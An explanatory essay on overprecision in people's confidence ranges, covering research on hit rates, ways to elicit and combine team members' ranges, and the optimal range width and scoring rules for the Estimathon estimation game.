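A team should usually make its range wider than feels natural, and how much wider depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes width. When people give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the answer, far fewer than 90 per cent of the ranges do. Psychologists call this overprecision and measure it with the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true answer.

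McConnell, who teaches a course on estimating software projects, gives every participant ten questions, such as the year of Alexander the Great's birth and the weight of the heaviest blue whale on record. He asks them to answer each with a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the correct value. According to Coding Horror's *How Good an Estimator Are You?*, an average of 2.8 of a person's ten ranges contain the correct value. Only 2 per cent of people get eight or more right, and nobody has ever got all ten. If their confidence were justified, 93 per cent would get at least eight, and 35 per cent would get all ten.

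These questions are obscure, which probably makes the result look worse than usual, but other studies also found that people's ranges were too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95 per cent ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the right answer 43 per cent of the time. They also cite a study by Alpert and Raiffa, whose students gave 98 per cent ranges that missed the right answer 42 per cent of the time.

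Knowing a subject doesn't prevent overprecision. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked computing professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about the computing industry and the university. People's ranges on their own subject were centred closer to the true answers but were narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices had about the same hit rate. The experts would still do better at Estimathon, where a narrow range that hits scores better than a wide one.

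### Being right and being informative

One explanation is that people set ranges as they would in conversation, where a very wide range is useless. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew the right answer was 159, but 90 per cent of them preferred "140 to 150".

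The 1997 study compared three groups of people who produced such ranges. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing a unit that felt comfortable, such as a decade or a century for a date. Another gave 95 per cent ranges, and the third gave a best guess and a "plus or minus". The 95 per cent ranges were not significantly wider than the others, so people seem to have largely ignored the number 95.

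People still gave wider ranges when they knew less, and the correlation between a range's width and its error was between 0.71 and 0.82. In the group that gave 95 per cent ranges, the typical distance from the middle of the range to the truth was about equal to the range's whole width. If someone says Mount Everest is 25,000 to 30,000 feet high, a listener should therefore expect the midpoint to be off by about 5,000 feet and should not assume that the range contains the true height.

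Widening these ranges enough to capture the true answer 95 per cent of the time would have made them nearly useless. Yaniv and Foster calculated how much each person would have had to widen their ranges, and the median factor was 17. At that factor, the Everest range would run from 15,000 feet below sea level to 70,000 feet above it.

The trade-off can't fully explain why ranges are too narrow, because people who knowingly gave up hits for informativeness would expect to miss. Students in classroom demonstrations are often surprised by how many of their ranges miss. McConnell says the rare person who gets seven or eight hits tends to apologise with "I made my ranges too wide", although those ranges were still too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) add that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but don't allow for them properly when they spread their probabilities.

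### Better ways to ask for a range

Asking for the two ends of a range separately helps. A person can give an 80 per cent range directly, or name one number that they are 90 per cent sure is too low and another that they are 90 per cent sure is too high. The two requests are logically equivalent, but in an experiment described in a LessWrong essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, ranges contained the true answer 39 per cent of the time when people were asked directly and 57 per cent of the time when they were asked for each end separately.

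This is probably because each question makes people search their memory again. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared such formats in 2004 and found that also asking for a middle value improved calibration, meaning the match between confidence and hit rate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen that asked different people for the two ends, and reports that the resulting ranges were wider than those of people who gave both. An Estimathon team could do this in a few seconds by having one member write a lower bound while another writes an upper one.

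Some methods don't ask for a range at a fixed confidence level at all:

- People can give a realistic low, a realistic high and a best guess, and only then say how sure they are. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts' 80 per cent ranges had a hit rate of 68.1 per cent with this method.
- People can divide 100 per cent among bins that cover every possible answer. In a study by Haran, Moore and Morewedge, people predicted the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead by assigning a probability to each of nine bins, from below 40°F to above 110°F. The resulting ranges were less overprecise than ones that people stated directly.

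Discussion may also widen ranges. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* collected experts' ranges before and after a workshop on coastal ecosystems in New Zealand. The ranges were wider afterwards, which the paper presents as evidence that groups can reduce overconfidence. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the experts would have widened their ranges on a second attempt without any discussion.

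We might expect the opposite from a team that is trying to agree. In the Zurich experiment, people who saw one another's guesses became more confident, even though the truth ended up closer to the edge of the group's answers. Dylan Kane told Math with Bad Drawings that the biggest challenge in running an Estimathon with students was that they struggled to make their ranges wide enough, even in teams. It seems safer to base a team's range on how far apart the members' guesses were before they talked.

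### Combining the members' ranges

If every member writes down a range, the team has to combine them into one. Suppose five members give these 90 per cent ranges for the number of steps in the world's longest staircase: 2,000 to 5,000, 3,000 to 8,000, 4,000 to 10,000, 6,000 to 12,000, and 10,000 to 30,000. The staircase has 11,674 steps, so only the last two ranges contain the answer.

| Rule | Combined range | Ratio of the ends | Result |
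|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the lower ends and mean of the upper ends | 5,000 to 13,000 | 2.6 | Hit |
| Median of the lower ends and median of the upper ends | 4,000 to 10,000 | 2.5 | Miss |
| Lower quartile of the lower ends and upper quartile of the upper ends | 3,000 to 12,000 | 4 | Hit |
| Average of the members' probabilities | 2,700 to 24,100 | 8.9 | Hit |
| Lowest lower end and highest upper end | 2,000 to 30,000 | 15 | Hit |

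With five people, the quartile rule uses the second-lowest of the lower ends and the second-highest of the upper ends. To average probabilities, the organiser treats each member's range as a bell curve with 5 per cent of its probability beyond each end. For any number of steps, each curve gives a probability that the answer is lower. The combined range runs from the number where these probabilities average 5 per cent to the number where they average 95 per cent.

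Averaging the ends of the ranges works less well than averaging guesses because the averaged range is only as wide as the five ranges are on average, which here is 8,000 steps. Its centre may be more accurate than most members' centres, but if every member's range is a quarter of the width it should be, the averaged range will be too.

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, tested these rules on three existing data sets. They formed random groups of different sizes, combined each group's ranges, and counted hits.

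| Who gave the ranges | Target | Mean or median of the ends | Quartile rule | Widest ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank traders and finance students, 20 questions | 90% | Well below the target in groups of any size | Much closer to the target | Close to 100% in large groups |
| Chicago students, 48 questions | 80% | Never above 65% | 81.5% in groups of eight | Above the target in large groups |
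| Business students, prices of 40 shares | 90% | Closest to the target | Above the target from groups of four | 99.4% in groups of eight |

The traders and finance students started with hit rates of 33 per cent on general knowledge and 22 per cent on economics and finance, so their ranges needed a lot of correction. The business students already had a hit rate of 82 per cent, and the quartile rule made their ranges too wide. Averaging probabilities corrected the bank data by about the right amount in one subject and too much in the other, but it corrected the Chicago students' ranges too little.

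Park and Budescu recommend the quartile rule for groups that are very overconfident and the median for groups that are only slightly so. They suggest that using the widest ends may be best for a small group, but in a large one the combined range keeps growing as people join, however much the members know. The quartile rule improved little beyond groups of four, which suits an Estimathon team.

A group has to know how overconfident it is before it can choose a rule. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), reads the research as generally suggesting that no mathematical fix will work consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot. The three data sets are consistent with his view of mathematical fixes, since the rule that nearly hit the target in Chicago overshot it on share prices.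 A team can choose better if it has counted how many of its ranges contained the right answer on a few dozen practice questions.

### The best width for an Estimathon score

Estimathon scoring penalises both wide ranges and misses, and a team can calculate the width that best balances the two. The best range to submit may not be a calibrated 90 per cent range.

Take one problem and hold the team's other answers fixed. Let G be the number of other good ranges, and let A be 10 plus their rounded-down ratios. If the team misses this problem, its score is A × 2^(13 − G). If it hits with a range whose ratio rounds down to k, the bracket grows to A + k but the multiplier halves, so the score is (A + k) × 2^(12 − G). With a chance p of a hit, the expected score is

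2^(12 − G) × [(1 − p) × 2A + p(A + k)] = 2^(12 − G) × [2A − p(A − k)]

The lowest score wins, so the team should choose the range with the largest value of p(A − k). G no longer appears in this expression, so the number of problems the team has missed doesn't affect the best width.

A hit with k equal to A leaves the score unchanged, and a hit with a larger k makes it worse. Liang and Liu include a problem on the number of possible chess games, where a range that reflects a team's uncertainty might span twenty powers of ten. Even if good, that range would add 10²⁰ to the bracket, so the team should bet on a much narrower range or leave the problem blank.

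To find the best width, the team needs to know how p grows with the ratio. Suppose that its belief is lognormal, so the base-ten logarithm of the answer follows a bell curve around the team's best guess, with standard deviation s. An s of 0.5 means that the answer has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 3.2 of the guess. For s = 0.2, the factor is 1.6. If the range extends by the same factor above and below the best guess and its ends have a ratio of R, then

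p = 2Φ(log₁₀ R / 2s) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. An A of 40 is what a team would have with ten other good ranges that cost 3 each. The table gives the chance of a hit and the expected fall in the score, compared with leaving the problem blank.

| Ratio just under | k | s = 0.5: hit | s = 0.5: fall in score | s = 0.2: hit | s = 0.2: fall in score |
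|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 24% | 12% | 55% | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 45% | 21% | 87% | 40% |
| 6 | 5 | 56% | 25% | **95%** | **41%** |
| 10 | 9 | **68%** | **26%** | 99% | 38% |
| 20 | 19 | 81% | 21% | 99.9% | 26% |
| 40 | 39 | 89% | 1% | Almost 100% | 1% |

The best ratio is just under 10 for the less certain team and just under 6 for the more certain one. Widening a range from a ratio of k to k + 1 helps only if it multiplies the chance of a hit by more than (A − k)/(A − k − 1). At k = 9, the less certain team's chance would have to rise from 68.3 to 70.5 per cent, but it would rise only to 70.2.

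"Just under" matters because the ratio rounds down. A range of 4,000 to 40,000 carries a penalty of 10, while 4,000 to 39,999 carries a penalty of 9 and is almost as likely to contain the answer. A range of 5,000 to 10,000 is even more wasteful, since the team could extend it to 14,999 and keep the same penalty of 2. In Kane's version, which rounds up, the ratio should be exactly a whole number.

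The best width also depends on A. This table gives the ratio that the range should stay just under, and the chance of a hit.

| s | Typical factor of error | A = 15 | A = 40 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 3 (98%) | 3 (98%) | 4 (99.7%) |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 (87%) | 6 (95%) | 8 (98%) |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5 (52%) | 10 (68%) | 17 (78%) |
| 1 | 10 | 6 (30%) | 11 (40%) | 22 (50%) |

The right confidence level depends on the problem. A team should be nearly certain of a hit on subjects it knows and accept worse than even odds on those it doesn't. If its other ranges are narrow, it should keep this one narrow too, because an extra point in the bracket raises its score by a larger proportion. Early in the game, the team should use the A it expects to finish with, not the 10 it starts with. If it isn't sure which of its other ranges are good, and they hit or miss independently of this one,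 the same formula works with a weighted average of the possible values of A. Each value's weight is its probability times 2^(12 − G), so outcomes with more misses count for more.

The hard part is choosing s, which overprecise teams underestimate. If a team's "90 per cent" ranges hit as rarely as those in McConnell's course, and its errors are lognormal and centred on the truth, its real s is about 4.6 times what it believes. With A = 40, a team that thinks s is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 hands in a range with a ratio just under 3. It expects to hit 98 per cent of the time but hits only 37 per cent of the time. Its expected fall in score is 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if it had used the correct s. If it had thought s was 0.2, it would have lost less than two percentage points of that fall.

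A rough starting point for s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the members' private guesses. If we use the logarithmic midpoints of the five staircase ranges as guesses, they run from about 3,200 to 17,300, with a geometric mean of 6,800 and an s of 0.25. With A = 40, the best ratio is just under 7, which gives a range of about 2,570 to 17,900. This range contains the answer. The method makes the range too wide if the members' errors are independent, because their average is then more accurate than a typical member's guess, and too narrow if they share a large error.

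### What a spare slip is worth

A team with a spare slip can split a wide range at its best guess and test the two pieces in turn, provided that the organiser announces at once whether each range is right. Suppose again that s is 0.5 and A is 40. The team first hands in the range from just over a seventh of its best guess up to the best guess. If that is wrong, it hands in the range from its best guess to almost seven times that.

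Together the two ranges cover nearly a factor of 49 and have a 91 per cent chance of containing the answer, but the team's score counts a ratio of only 6. The team can now expect its score to fall by 39 per cent instead of 26. In this model, a spare slip is worth exactly as much as halving s, because each range has to cover only one side of the best guess.

The gain is smaller when the team already knows the answer fairly well. With s = 0.2, a second slip raises the expected fall from 41 to 47 per cent. A team therefore gains more by using the five spare slips in the usual game on the staircase than by tightening a range for a quantity that somebody half remembers. If teams learn their results only at the end, splitting the range doesn't work, and a spare slip helps only if somebody has a better idea later.

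All these calculations minimise the expected score. If a team cares only about beating a rival's final score of T with its last slip, it should instead submit the widest range that would still beat T if it contained the answer. To beat T, k must be less than T/2^(12 − G) − A. If no positive k satisfies this, the team can't win with that slip.

### Scores that reward honest ranges

An organiser who wants people to reveal how unsure they are can use an interval score instead. A score is proper if people get their best expected result by reporting what they really believe. Park and Budescu describe one by Jose and Winkler that does this for ranges. Leaving out a constant and counting penalties as positive, a range from L to U costs

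(α/2)(U − L) + the distance from the true answer to the nearer end, if the range misses

where α is the chance of a miss that the organiser asks for. For 90 per cent ranges, α is 0.1, so each unit of width costs 0.05 and each unit by which the range misses costs 1.

A person does best under this scoring rule by giving an honest 90 per cent range. Raising the lower end by one small unit reduces the penalty by 0.05 for certain but adds 1 if the answer lies below the range. This is worth doing as long as the person thinks the chance of that happening is less than 5 per cent. The best lower end is therefore the number they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too high. By the same reasoning, the best upper end is the number they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too low.

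The two estimates of United Nations membership show how the scores differ in penalising a near miss. In Estimathon, 50 to 300 is a good range with a penalty of 6, while 140 to 150 is wrong and would have been no worse if it had missed by a thousand. Under the interval score for 90 per cent ranges, 50 to 300 has a penalty of 12.5, while 140 to 150 has a penalty of 9.5, made up of 0.5 for its width and 9 for its miss. The narrower range therefore does better, in line with the preference of 90 per cent of people. If the organiser asks for 95 per cent ranges, width counts half as much, and the wide range does better, with a penalty of 6.25 against 9.25.

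The interval score depends on units, so a contest with questions about both staircases and populations should apply it to logarithms. The top of an honest 90 per cent range is then about 44 times the bottom when s is 0.5, and about 4.5 times when s is 0.2. For the same values of s, the best Estimathon ranges for A = 40 had ratios of just under 10 and just under 6. Estimathon therefore rewards ranges that are too narrow for 90 per cent confidence on subjects a team barely knows, and a little too wide on subjects it knows better. As a result, nobody can tell how confident a team is from the ranges it submits.

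A proper score can still be unpleasant to use. Greenberg (2018) designed an app that teaches people to judge their own uncertainty, and reports in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that people got confused in testing when a correct range earned no positive points. The penalty form of the interval score never gives positive points, because it penalizes width even when the range is correct. Greenberg also wants small changes in a range to make only small changes in the score. The interval score meets this requirement, but Estimathon's doesn't, since moving one end of a range by one step can double a team's score.

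*Humility*, a party game that Math with Bad Drawings compares with Estimathon, ranks the correct ranges by width. When three players guessed the height of the tallest living tree, 383 feet, a range of 100 to 10,000 feet earned two points because the other two players' ranges reached into the millions of feet. Ranking by width stops people from writing "zero to infinity", but the best width depends on how wide the other players' ranges are, so a player who is very unsure may still benefit from gambling on a narrow range. For practice, a team would learn more from the interval score and a running count of its hits, and could then use that record to choose s when it plays Estimathon.
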